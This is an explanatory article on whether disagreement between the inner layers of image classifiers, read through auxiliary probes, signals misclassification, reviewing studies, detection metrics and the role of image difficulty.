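# Layer disagreement as a sign of classifier error: whether misclassified inputs have inconsistent hidden representations

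## What does it mean to catch a classifier's error from its inner layers?

Layer disagreement is a proposed warning sign that a neural network classifier has made a mistake. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this in a series of steps, called layers, and users ordinarily see only the output of the last one. Researchers can attach small additional classifiers to the inner layers to check which class each layer points to. The hope, which took shape in work on image classifiers in the late 2010s, is that these inner answers differ from the final one more often when the network is wrong. Someone using the network could then spot a likely mistake without knowing the right answer.

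### From image to answer

*Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) describes a network with M inner layers as a nested function, F_final(F_M(… F_1(x))). Layer 1 turns the image x into a list of numbers, layer 2 turns that list into another, and so on. The list an inner layer produces for an input is the input's hidden representation at that layer, and the numbers in the list are activations.

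Kaya and colleagues' main case study is VGG-16, an image network, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The network classifies about 59% of test images correctly. Kaya and colleagues attached six inner classifiers to it, spaced from about 15% to 90% of the way through its computation. In one example, the network misclassified a picture of a banana as ice cream. The earliest inner classifier correctly classified the picture as a banana, but the other five were wrong. Kaya and colleagues think the fruit's overall shape was enough for the early classifier, while finer details, such as the exposed top of the banana, caused the last layer's error.

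The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, giving class k with logit zₖ the probability exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If there were only three classes and the banana picture received logits of 3 for ice cream, 2 for banana and 1 for lemon, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's final answer is the most probable class, ice cream, and the probability of that class, 0.67, is the softmax confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made it the standard baseline for detecting errors, but they also warned against taking it literally. Because the exponential grows fast, small changes in the logits cause large changes in the probabilities (a logit of 4 for ice cream would raise the confidence from 0.67 to 0.84).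 Their classifier of handwritten digits also gave random noise a confidence of 91%.

### Training an auxiliary classifier

Inner layers have no logits, so getting a prediction from one requires a separate classifier that takes its activations as input. The usual method comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which calls these classifiers "probes" and compares them to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

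To train an auxiliary classifier at layer l, a researcher freezes the network's weights, runs the labelled training images through it, and stores the activations h of layer l for each image. The auxiliary classifier computes softmax(Wh + b), where W is a matrix with one row of weights per class and b holds one offset per class. Each class's score is therefore a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Training adjusts only W and b to make the true label more probable. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the average over training images of −log(probability of the true label). If the auxiliary classifier gives "banana" a probability of 0.24, the banana picture adds 1.43 to the sum being averaged, compared with 0.11 if the probability were 0.9.

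This fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. A poor probe therefore mostly reflects the representation it reads rather than an unlucky training run. Storing the activations also saves time. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second by running them through their network, but 6,000 a second by reading stored activations from disk.

The main practical obstacle to probing inner layers is their size. The first block of ResNet-50, another image network, produces 28 × 28 × 256 activations, about 200,000 numbers. A probe for 1,000 classes would need some 200 million weights and could memorise its training data. Alain and Bengio pooled each of the 256 channels into a single number, which reduces the probe to 256,000 weights. For a different network, they kept 1,000 randomly chosen activations.

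One can also train the network and its inner classifiers together from scratch. Kaya and colleagues tried both methods. On Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16's best inner classifier reached 63.1% accuracy with joint training, compared with 59.3% with a frozen network. But joint training produces a different network, which makes different mistakes. Freezing suits a network already in use because it leaves every final answer unchanged.

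A probe shows what a linear rule can recover from a layer. The network never computes Wh + b at that layer, so "layer 3 favours banana" is shorthand for "a linear classifier trained on layer 3 predicts banana".

### Some disagreement is normal

Alain and Bengio placed probes after each of the sixteen blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On validation images, the probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first block to 77% after the eighth, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last, rising only once, by one percentage point. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, since each works only from the output of the one before, but they change the form of that information so that the classes are easier to separate with a linear rule. Training requires this separability only at the last layer, and the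 gradual improvement before it is a by-product.

The finding has held up for networks of this type. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that probe accuracy rises almost linearly with depth in a deeper ResNet and in a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. The finding is less certain for general-purpose models. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues ran more than 144,000 probing evaluations on vision and language models and found that the last layer's output is often not the best place to probe. When they tested probes on increasingly corrupted images, the best layer to probe moved earlier. However, their probes mostly learned tasks for which the models had no answer of their own, whereas error detection checks an answer the network has already given.

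In ResNet-50, the last probe is right on 69% of images and the first on only 6%, so on at least 63% of images the last probe is right and the first is wrong. The two may still agree on easy images. A detector that flagged any mismatch between the earliest and latest layers would therefore flag at least 63% of images even though the last probe classifies them correctly.

Aketi, Panda and Roy (2020) wrote in *Relevant-features based Auxiliary Cells for Energy Efficient Detection of Natural Errors* that misclassified examples lack consistent hidden representations. They meant that these representations are less consistent, on average, than those of correctly classified examples, and this is the claim worth testing.

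### Measuring agreement on one input

A simple measure of layer agreement is the fraction of consulted layers whose auxiliary classifier outputs the final answer:

agreement(x) = (consulted layers that output the final answer) / (all consulted layers)

In the banana picture example with six inner classifiers, the first outputs "banana". Suppose the second and third output "lemon" and the last three output "ice cream". The final answer is "ice cream", and three of the six classifiers match it, so agreement is 3/6 = 0.5.

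The score measures agreement with the final answer, not with the truth, so the correct "banana" and the incorrect "lemon" lower it by the same amount. It also ignores the order of the layers. An image on which the last three inner classifiers disagreed with the final answer would also score 0.5, even though late disagreement is more unusual because probes improve with depth. The score also depends on which layers are included. If only the last three were used, the banana picture would score 1.0 and the mistake would go unnoticed.

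### Scoring a detector

When a classifier is in use, the true label is unknown, so a detector has to work from what the network computes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, formalise the task with a confidence function g and a threshold τ. The system accepts the network's answer if g(x) ≥ τ and otherwise filters the input out, for instance by passing it to a person. Either agreement or softmax confidence can serve as g. With agreement as g and τ = 0.6, the system filters out the banana picture.

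Labels come in only afterwards, when researchers score the detector on test data. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 inputs and gets 100 wrong, and a detector produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Network right | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of mistakes that the detector flags, 60/100 = 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags, 90/900 = 10%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are mistakes, 60/150 = 40%. Of the 850 accepted answers, 40 are wrong, so relying only on accepted answers lowers the error rate from 10% to 4.7%. Accuracy would be a poor measure of the detector here, because a useless detector that never flagged anything would sort 900 inputs correctly, while this one sorts 870 correctly.

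All these figures depend on the threshold. Moving it from strict to lenient traces out a curve, and the area under the curve summarizes the detector's performance in one number. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. Its area equals the probability that a randomly chosen mistake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, here called recall. Both curves require a graded score. Aketi and colleagues used a yes-or-no vote, which yields a single point, so they reported rates and no ROC area.

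The two areas respond differently to how common mistakes are. If the detection rate stays at 60% and the false-alarm rate at 10%, but the network makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000, the detector flags 12 of the 20 mistakes and 98 of the 980 correct answers, and precision falls from 40% to 11%. The detector is no worse at telling mistakes from correct answers, but there are fewer mistakes to find. The ROC area uses only the two rates, so it doesn't change, while the precision-recall area drops. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, explain that a detector that guesses at random has a precision-recall area equal to the share of positives, which here is the network's error rate. For the three image classifiers that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested, this chance level was 1.7%, 5% and 21%. Between the 5% network and the 21% one, the ROC area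 of softmax confidence fell from 93% to 87%, while its precision-recall area rose from 43% to 62%.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give the exact relation between the ROC area and the precision-recall area. Both depend on the false-alarm rates at thresholds set to the score of each mistake in turn. The ROC area is one minus the average of these rates. For the precision-recall area, each rate is first divided by the share of all inputs flagged at that threshold. The area is then one minus the product of the average ratio and the share of correct answers. The division gives extra weight to false alarms among the most suspicious inputs.

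Researchers disagree about whether to prefer the ROC area or the precision-recall area. Saito and Rehmsmeier favour precision-recall when positives are rare, and a simulation in *Metrics reloaded* (2022) shows why. With few positives, the ROC area was 0.95, but the average precision, which is closely related to the precision-recall area, was only 0.32. McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on whether the top of the list matters most, not on how rare positives are. The top does matter most to a reviewer who has time to check only a few flagged inputs. Either way, a precision-recall area means little unless the network's error rate is reported with it.

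Papers also differ on what counts as "positive". Hendrycks and Gimpel computed the area under the precision-recall curve twice, once with mistakes as positives and once with correct answers as positives. *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026) does the same. Aketi and colleagues treat correct answers as positives, so their "true negative rate" is the detection rate and their "false negative rate" is the false-alarm rate.

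Jaeger and colleagues also point out that a method that alters the classifier changes the set of mistakes to be found. Such a method can make the classifier worse and still look better at catching errors, because it adds mistakes that are easy to catch. Auxiliary classifiers avoid this problem when the network is frozen, but not when the two are trained together.

### Mistakes, unfamiliar inputs and attacks

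Work on "abnormal" inputs often mixes three aims. The first is to flag ordinary errors, such as a normal photograph of a banana that the network classifies as ice cream. The second is to flag unfamiliar inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, such as a chest X-ray given to a network trained only on Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. The third is to flag manipulated inputs, such as a banana photograph whose pixels an attacker has subtly changed so that the network classifies it as ice cream. The claim that misclassified inputs have inconsistent representations across layers is about ordinary errors, so success at the other two tasks is only indirect evidence for it.

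A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a typical one. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier for apes and bears that meets a breed of ape missing from its training data, where the answer "ape" is still right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that doubt about which label fits differs from doubt about whether the input is of a familiar kind. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. A detector based on distances between activations told the dogs from the familiar images with an ROC area of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had never required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat. For ordinary errors, doubt about the label is the right thing to measure. In tests on 56 models, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026)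 found that detectors based on softmax confidence were much worse at telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones when the network had misclassified the familiar ones.

Unlike ordinary photographs, manipulated inputs come from an attacker who can adapt to the detector. In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard (2020) expect that an attack aimed at the activations their detector uses would defeat it.

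Gorbett and Blanchard's main result, an ROC area of 0.973 on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes), comes from one detector trained on misclassified, unfamiliar, corrupted and manipulated images together. Their network misclassified only 475 of the 10,000 ordinary test images, so the pooled figure could be high even if the detector were mediocre on those 475. Their test sets were also half correct and half erroneous. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would be far lower on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where fewer than one answer in twenty is wrong.

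## Do misclassified inputs produce different activations from correctly classified ones?

Misclassified inputs could produce different activations from correctly classified ones in several ways. Their activations at a single layer might have features that a detector can learn to recognise, or might lie among those of training examples from several classes. The class that the activations most resemble might also change between layers, such as from banana early on to ice cream later. Papers often treat these claims as one, but only the last is about inconsistency across layers. If an image lay among a mix of bananas and ice creams at every layer, but ice creams were always the majority, its layers would agree.

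### Recognising errors from one layer

Besides their pooled detector, Gorbett and Blanchard trained a separate detector for each kind of faulty input. Each detector was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that puts a flat boundary between two groups, as far as possible from the nearest examples of both. For each image, the SVM received the activations of the network's last hidden layer, along with the softmax probabilities sorted from largest to smallest. The ROC areas were:

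| Network and dataset | Softmax confidence, misclassified | SVM, misclassified | SVM, corrupted | SVM, unfamiliar | SVM, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.939 | 0.982 | 0.970 to 1.000 | 0.980 to 1.000 |
| WideResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.994 | 0.992 to 0.994 | 0.887 to 1.000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.853 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 0.897 to 0.983 | 0.875 to 1.000 |

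(The SVM's ImageNet figures assume that Gorbett and Blanchard's table has two column headings swapped, because the pooled ROC area in their abstract appears there under "AUPR". If the headings are right, the SVM's figure for misclassified images is 0.868.)

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, ordinary errors were the hardest kind to detect. The SVM barely beat softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 and did worse on Tiny ImageNet. These results are from held-out images, which matters because the CIFAR-10 detector had 2,058 features per image and only about 760 training images, so it could have memorised its training data.

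The activations of misclassified images partly resemble those of other faulty inputs. Gorbett and Blanchard trained an SVM on corrupted, unfamiliar and manipulated CIFAR-10 images but no ordinary errors, and it still detected ordinary errors with an ROC area of 0.863. This is well above chance, but softmax confidence did better, at 0.930. In another test, which kept only images with a softmax confidence above 0.99999, the SVM scored 0.922 and confidence was nearly useless at 0.513. However, this test pooled ordinary errors with other faulty inputs.

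So a detector can often identify errors from activations and softmax probabilities together. These results cannot show whether layers disagree, because the activations come from only one layer.

### Neighbours from several classes

Another approach is to look up which training images a new image resembles at each layer. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, stored the activations of all training images. For a new image x, they found the 75 training images with the most similar activations at each layer. They then counted how many of these neighbours, over all layers, spoke against a candidate class j:

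α(x, j) = Σ over layers (number of neighbours at that layer whose label is not j)

To decide whether a count is high, they compared it with the counts for several hundred labelled images held out of training. The p-value of class j is the share of these images whose count for their own label is at least α(x, j). The method predicts the class with the largest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's "credibility".

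With three layers and 75 neighbours per layer, a picture has 225 neighbours. Suppose 150 are ice creams and 75 are bananas, so the count against ice cream is 75. If 60 of 750 held-out images have counts of at least 75, ice cream has a credibility of 60/750 = 0.08. The bananas could be spread evenly, with 25 in each layer, so that ice cream is the majority in all three. But the count would be the same if all 75 bananas were in one layer, which would then disagree with the other two. Low credibility therefore shows weak support in the training data, which may or may not come from disagreement between layers.

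Papernot and McDaniel argue that an error must show up in the hidden representations, because the input starts in its correct class and some layer must have moved it closer to the wrong one. However, the input starts in its correct class only in the sense that its true label is fixed. Its pixels may already look more like training images of another class, so the network can misclassify it without any layer changing that.

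Their clearest gains over softmax confidence were on unfamiliar and manipulated inputs. For example, when they showed letters to a network trained on handwritten digits, credibility averaged 6% and softmax confidence 33%. They also searched for ordinary test images where the method gave high credibility to a class other than the dataset's label. Many of these images had wrong or ambiguous labels, such as a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9. Some apparent errors with strong support from their neighbours are therefore mistakes in the dataset.

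In a more recent example, a misclassified image's nearest neighbours changed between layers. *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) presents a method that estimates the uncertainty of numerical predictions from nearby training examples at several layers. To illustrate it, Jimenez and Katzfuss trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and picked two test images. The network misread the first, a 9, as a 5. This image's nearest neighbours were all nines at one hidden layer and a mix of nines and fives at the next. The network read the second image, an 8, correctly, and its neighbours were eights at both layers. The 9 was also twice as far from its neighbours as the 8 was at the first of these layers, and five times as far at the second. This is what inconsistency across layers would look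 like, but it is only an illustration because it includes just one image of each kind.

### Layers that point to different classes

Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tested on many images whether agreement between layers is linked to correct classification. For each class and layer, they estimated how densely the activations of that class's training images cluster around any given point. A layer's inferred class for a new image is the class with the highest density at that image's activations.

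In one example, a network with three convolutional layers misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 1. The classes inferred from the three layers were 1, 6 and 6, so only one matched the final answer. The same network classified a 3 correctly, with inferred classes 3, 3 and 2, so two of the three matched.

Xiao and colleagues then computed Spearman's rank correlation between correctness and layer agreement, using four image datasets and three networks. They report p-values of at most 3.09 × 10⁻²⁶, but no correlation coefficients. A p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were no link. It is a poor measure of the link's strength, because with enough inputs even a weak correlation produces a tiny p-value. Each test set has 10,000 images, so a correlation of about 0.11 would produce a p-value that small (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). The results rule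 out chance, but the link may still be too weak to be of much use.

Like precision, a correlation coefficient would depend on the network's error rate. If a detector flags 60% of mistakes and 10% of correct answers, its flags have a correlation of 0.42 with error when the network is wrong on 10% of inputs, but 0.22 when it is wrong on 2%.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, examined the point at which the layers settle on an answer. They placed nearest-neighbour classifiers at the input, after a series of layers and at the softmax output. Each one finds the 30 training images most similar to the new image at that point and outputs their most common label. Let ŷₘ(x) be the output at point m and ŷ(x) the network's final answer. The prediction depth of x is then

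depth(x) = the smallest l such that ŷₘ(x) = ŷ(x) for every m ≥ l

Suppose six such classifiers, numbered 1 to 6, output banana, lemon, lemon, ice cream, ice cream and ice cream, and the final answer is ice cream. The prediction depth is 4, because classifier 3 is the last one that disagrees with the final answer. If all but the fifth output ice cream, the depth is 6, even though five of the six agree with the final answer. Like the agreement score, prediction depth doesn't depend on the true label.

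Baldock and colleagues trained 250 copies of an image network, ResNet18, on each of four datasets. They trained each copy on a random 90% of the training images and tested it on the remaining 10%. On all four datasets, answers with a small prediction depth were more likely to be right.

Prediction depth was also related to consistency between training runs. For each image, Baldock and colleagues measured the share of networks that chose the consensus class, meaning the class that most of the networks chose. This share was always high for images with a small average depth. As depth increased, the lowest share they observed fell roughly linearly. In a separate group of 25 networks, an image's depth in one network also predicted how much the other 24 agreed with each other.

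Prediction depth was linked to consistency whether the consensus class was right or wrong. When networks reached a wrong answer in their early layers, they tended to give the same wrong answer across training runs. Prediction depth seems to measure how strongly the data and the training method determine an answer. It predicts accuracy because strongly determined answers are usually right.

### Does difficulty cause both?

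These findings suggest another explanation, that hard or ambiguous images may cause both the disagreement and the error. If so, inconsistency is a sign of difficulty and is related to error only through that difficulty.

A made-up example shows how this could produce a convincing detector. Suppose 800 of 1,000 images are easy and 200 are hard. The network misclassifies 2% of the easy images and 40% of the hard ones. Its layers disagree on 10% of the easy images and 60% of the hard ones, regardless of whether the final answer is right. The layers then disagree on about 50 of the network's 96 errors (52%) and about 150 of its 904 correct answers (17%). Flagging disagreement would be useful here, since 25% of flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 6% of the rest. But it would not help separate right answers from wrong ones among the hard images, where 40% of answers are wrong whether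 the layers agree or not.

There is evidence for both parts of this explanation. *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) tested several image classifiers, including vision transformers, on generated images of graded difficulty, and all became less accurate as difficulty increased. On the link between difficulty and disagreement, Baldock and colleagues found that the images ResNet18 settled only at its last layer were often mislabelled or visually confusing. The average depth at which images settled was also lowest for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and highest for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) found that one model's representation of an image is enough to predict how much several vision models differ in their representations of it, so some disagreement seems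 to come from the image itself.

However, difficulty comes in several kinds, and they affect the layers differently. Baldock and colleagues compared an image's depth when it was new to the network with its depth when the network had trained on it. A small depth after training means that the network easily connects the image with others that share its label. They describe four extreme cases, with birds from CIFAR-10 as examples:

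| Kind of image | Depth when new | Depth after training | Usual answer when new | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | Low | Right | Small garden birds |
| Looks like a different class | Low | High | Wrong | Birds flying against a blue background, which look like airplanes |
| Ambiguous without its label | High | Low | Often wrong | Ostriches |
| Ambiguous | High | High | Varies between training runs | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

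The bird that looks like an airplane is misclassified even though its layers agree, so layer disagreement cannot reveal the error. An ostrich comes closest to the original idea of an inconsistent error, because its neighbours are mostly birds in the early layers and mostly members of the wrong class in later ones. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images nearest to this extreme, the full network classified 25% correctly, while the nearest-neighbour classifier at layer 4 classified 98% correctly. But Baldock and colleagues could identify these images only by training on them with their true labels, which a detector in use does not have.

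Testing whether layer disagreement is linked to error beyond difficulty would require holding difficulty fixed. One way is to group test images by how much human labellers disagree about them, then compare layer agreement for correctly and incorrectly classified images within each group. If difficulty for humans fully explained the link, the gap between correct and incorrect classifications would disappear. The measure of difficulty must come from outside the layers, so prediction depth would make the argument circular because it is itself a measure of layer disagreement.

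Another way is to take a single image and compare the training runs that classified it correctly with those that misclassified it. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks that would suit this test, because each image was left out of training for about 25 of them. They recorded depth and correctness each time, but their plots of accuracy against depth pool different images, so the plots cannot separate the two explanations.

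In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) provided most of what is needed for the comparison with human labellers. They trained a VGG-16 network that classified 89.93% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and computed each image's prediction depth. They examined this alongside disagreement among people, using a dataset with 51 human labels per image.

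Meng and colleagues found errors on images that people label easily and on which the network also settled early. For example, the network classified a truck without a cabin as a ship at a very low prediction depth. On other images that people label easily, the network settled late, often because of cluttered backgrounds or text. It classified some of these correctly but got others wrong, including airplanes with contrails that it classified as birds. They suspect that a contrail looked like a bird's neck or leg. How hard an image is for people therefore does not explain all disagreement between layers or all errors. But they chose these cases to demonstrate a visual analysis tool and give no rates, so the cases cannot show whether disagreement predicts error among equally difficult images.

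### Tests on transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, and vision transformers may have a different normal pattern across layers. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the hidden layers of one network of each type. Classes became steadily easier to separate with depth in the convolutional network, as is usual. In the transformer, they became harder to separate over some of the early blocks before becoming easier again, so disagreement involving those blocks could be normal.

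Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Fusion*, measured how much layers disagree on errors. For each of 16 datasets, they trained small classifiers on each of the 12 layers of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer that they kept frozen. The last layer's classifier supplied the final answer. For each pair of layers, they took the images that both classifiers got wrong and computed the cosine distance between the two lists of logits, which is 0 when the lists are proportional. This distance tended to be smaller on datasets where inner layers correctly classified more of the images the last layer got wrong (r = −0.77). Di Salvo and colleagues conclude that the layers give correlated, slightly different readings of one shared signal.

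That fits poorly with the idea that errors are conflicts between layers. But the correlation is across 16 datasets and covers only images that both layers misclassify. Without the same distances for correctly classified images, we cannot tell whether errors are less consistent than correct answers.

*Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports a result that supports the idea that layer disagreement is a sign of error. It used classifiers at different layers of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to tell AI-generated images from real ones. These classifiers had relatively few misclassified images in common. With only two classes, two layers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose an inner layer and the last layer each misclassify 10% of images, with 2% in common. The inner layer then disagrees with 80% of the last layer's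 wrong answers and only 9% of its right ones. With more classes, the calculation is less simple because two layers can both be wrong and still disagree.

Training also affects how early a transformer's layers reach the right answer. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) further trained an ImageNet transformer on blurred photographs. Its accuracy on new blurred photographs rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Among photographs that at least one layer classified correctly, the correct class also appeared at an earlier layer on average than before. The extra training produced both changes, even though blurred photographs were no easier for people. A comparison of right and wrong answers to the same image should therefore use networks with similar training. Otherwise, differences in training could produce the link between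 disagreement and error, just as differences in image difficulty could.

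## How often does an inner layer hold the right answer when the output is wrong?

The banana picture that VGG-16 misclassified as ice cream was one of many images that an inner layer classified correctly when the final layer did not. Kaya and colleagues ran all 10,000 Tiny ImageNet test images through the frozen network and its six auxiliary classifiers. The final answer was right for 59% of the images, but at least one of the seven answers, including the final one, was right for 75%.

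### Overthinking

Kaya and colleagues say a network "overthinks" an image if an inner layer already has the right answer before the last layer. Overthinking is wasteful if the final answer is also right, because the network could have stopped earlier. Only 4% of the images needed VGG-16's last layer to be classified correctly. Overthinking is destructive if the final answer is wrong. VGG-16 overthought destructively on 16% of the images, which made up 39% of its errors.

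Inner classifiers at every depth got some of these misclassified images right. If each image counts towards the earliest classifier that got it right, the six classifiers account for 3, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 1 percentage points of the 16. Kaya and colleagues found 46 images that, like the banana picture, only the earliest classifier got right, about 1% of the errors.

"Shallow-Deep Networks" tested four networks on three datasets and found that up to half of a network's errors were destructive overthinking, where an inner layer has the right answer but the final output is wrong. The share seems to depend on the dataset. The percentage of images that at least one layer got right exceeded the final accuracy by 4 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on Tiny ImageNet. If these are averages over the four networks, destructive overthinking makes up about 53%, 43% and 33% of errors. The figure of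 one half would then come from CIFAR-10, which has the fewest classes, so a layer is most likely to be right by luck.

Kaya and colleagues found a more extreme pattern in a VGG-16 with a backdoor, an attack that made it classify almost any CIFAR-10 image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On such images, accuracy fell late in the network, from 87% at the fourth auxiliary classifier to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the last layer.

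In ordinary errors where an inner classifier was right, it gave the right class a probability of only about 0.3 on average, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions. This low confidence makes those correct answers hard to use. Kaya and colleagues tried stopping at the first inner classifier whose confidence passed a threshold. With the frozen VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 58.6% to 60.4% at best, far short of 75%.

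### The confusion score

Kaya and colleagues then looked for a signal that does not require the true label. Their confusion score measures how far the final probabilities are from those of each inner classifier. For inner classifier i, the L1 distance adds up the absolute differences over all classes k:

Dᵢ(x) = Σₖ |p_final,ₖ(x) − pᵢ,ₖ(x)|

The raw score is the sum of Dᵢ(x) over the six inner classifiers. It is normalised by subtracting the mean raw score of the training images and then dividing by the standard deviation, so training images score 0 on average.

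Suppose the final probabilities for ice cream, banana and lemon are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An inner classifier with probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 predicts banana, and its distance from the final output is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.74. Another with 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 also predicts ice cream, but its distance is still 0.44. The confusion score, unlike the agreement score, therefore also rises when layers predict the same class with different probabilities.

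For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the confusion score averaged −0.29 for correctly classified test images and 0.71 for misclassified ones. Softmax confidence averaged 0.93 and 0.71, respectively. Kaya and colleagues point out that the two confusion averages are more than one standard deviation apart, while the two confidence averages are less than one apart.

They also compared how many errors look normal on each measure. Compared with the average correctly classified image, 228 of the 4,135 misclassified images (5.5%) had a lower confusion score, and 980 (24%) had a higher softmax confidence. A detector with its threshold at that average would catch 94.5% of errors using confusion and 76% using confidence.

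The comparison would be fair if both detectors had the same false-alarm rate, but setting each threshold at the mean does not ensure this. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so an average of 0.93 could come from many values near 1 and a few much lower ones. For example, if 80% of right answers had a confidence of 0.99 and 20% had 0.69, the detector would flag only 20% of right answers. If confusion scores were symmetric around their average, a threshold there would flag 50%. Confusion would then catch more errors partly because it flagged more images, both right and wrong. Raising the confidence threshold until it also flagged half of the right answers would catch more than 76% of errors, and perhaps more than 94.5%. Kaya and colleagues found that errors have higher confusion scores on average, but they do not report the false-alarm rates, so their results do not show that confusion is a better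 detector than confidence.

### Growing certainty in the wrong class

Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, followed errors through a much deeper network, a ResNet with 54 blocks and an output after each one. They trained the network and all its outputs together, by minimising

J = γ Σₖ Lₖ + L_final

where Lₖ is the average cross-entropy of the output after block k, L_final is that of the last layer, and γ is a weight. They prove that if a deep enough network can make the loss shrink exponentially from block to block, J has an upper limit J̄ that does not depend on the network's depth. Each inner output with a loss above some level ε adds at least γε to J, so at most J̄/(γε) outputs can exceed that level. With their weight of γ = 0.02 and a limit of, say, 0.5, at most 25 outputs could have a loss above 1, however many layers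 the network had. Extra layers then mostly repeat an answer that earlier ones have reached.

The proof covers only training images, and test images behaved differently. On CIFAR-10, the average test loss first fell with depth and then rose again. The loss of correctly classified images levelled off near zero, while misclassified images were assigned to the wrong class with increasing confidence. Püttschneider and colleagues suggest that this may explain why destructive overthinking occurs mainly at the first outputs. Predictions for misclassified images were still less certain, on average, than those for correctly classified ones.

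They also tracked the distances that make up the confusion score and found that inner predictions converged on the final one well before the last layer. Most of a summed confusion score would therefore come from the early layers, where some disagreement is normal. But joint training pushes every layer towards the right class, so inner predictions may converge later in a frozen network.

### Recovery rates in a vision transformer

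In *Zero Time Waste*, Wołczyk, Wójcik and colleagues (2021) expressed the same idea as a ratio called hindsight improvability, the share of a classifier's misclassified inputs that at least one earlier classifier got right. They write that VGG-16 could avoid over 60% of its mistakes by using these earlier answers, raising its accuracy from 71.5% to 82.9%. These numbers are inconsistent, because that rise would remove 11.4 of 28.5 percentage points of error, which is 40%, and leave the other 60%.

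Di Salvo and colleagues applied the measurement to the 12 layers of DINOv2 and called it the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (oracle accuracy − last-layer accuracy) / (100 − last-layer accuracy)

The oracle accuracy is the percentage of images that at least one layer classifies correctly. On ImageNet, the last layer was right on 78.1% of images and the oracle accuracy was 82.0%. The recovery rate, which is the share of the last layer's errors that an earlier layer classified correctly, was therefore 3.9/21.9, or 18%.

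All 12 auxiliary classifiers were small neural networks with 128 hidden units rather than linear classifiers, including the one on layer 12 that supplied the final answer. Across the 16 datasets, layers 1 to 11 held the right answer for between 18% (ImageNet) and 76% (MNIST and the STL-10 photographs) of the last layer's errors. Some of these rates are based on very few errors, with only 29 on STL-10 and 20 on a set of flower photographs.

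Di Salvo and colleagues then asked whether a few layers did most of the recovering. For each inner layer ℓ, they took the share c_ℓ of last-layer errors that it got right, and divided it by the sum over all inner layers to get c̃_ℓ. The spread is the entropy of these values:

H = −Σ c̃_ℓ log c̃_ℓ

The entropy H of the corrections across layers is 0 if one layer makes them all and log 11 (about 2.40) if all eleven layers contribute equally. On ImageNet, the correction counts give an H of about 1.25, because layers 10 and 11 account for 82% of the corrections. On PCam, a set of tissue images in two classes, H is about 2.39, almost the maximum.

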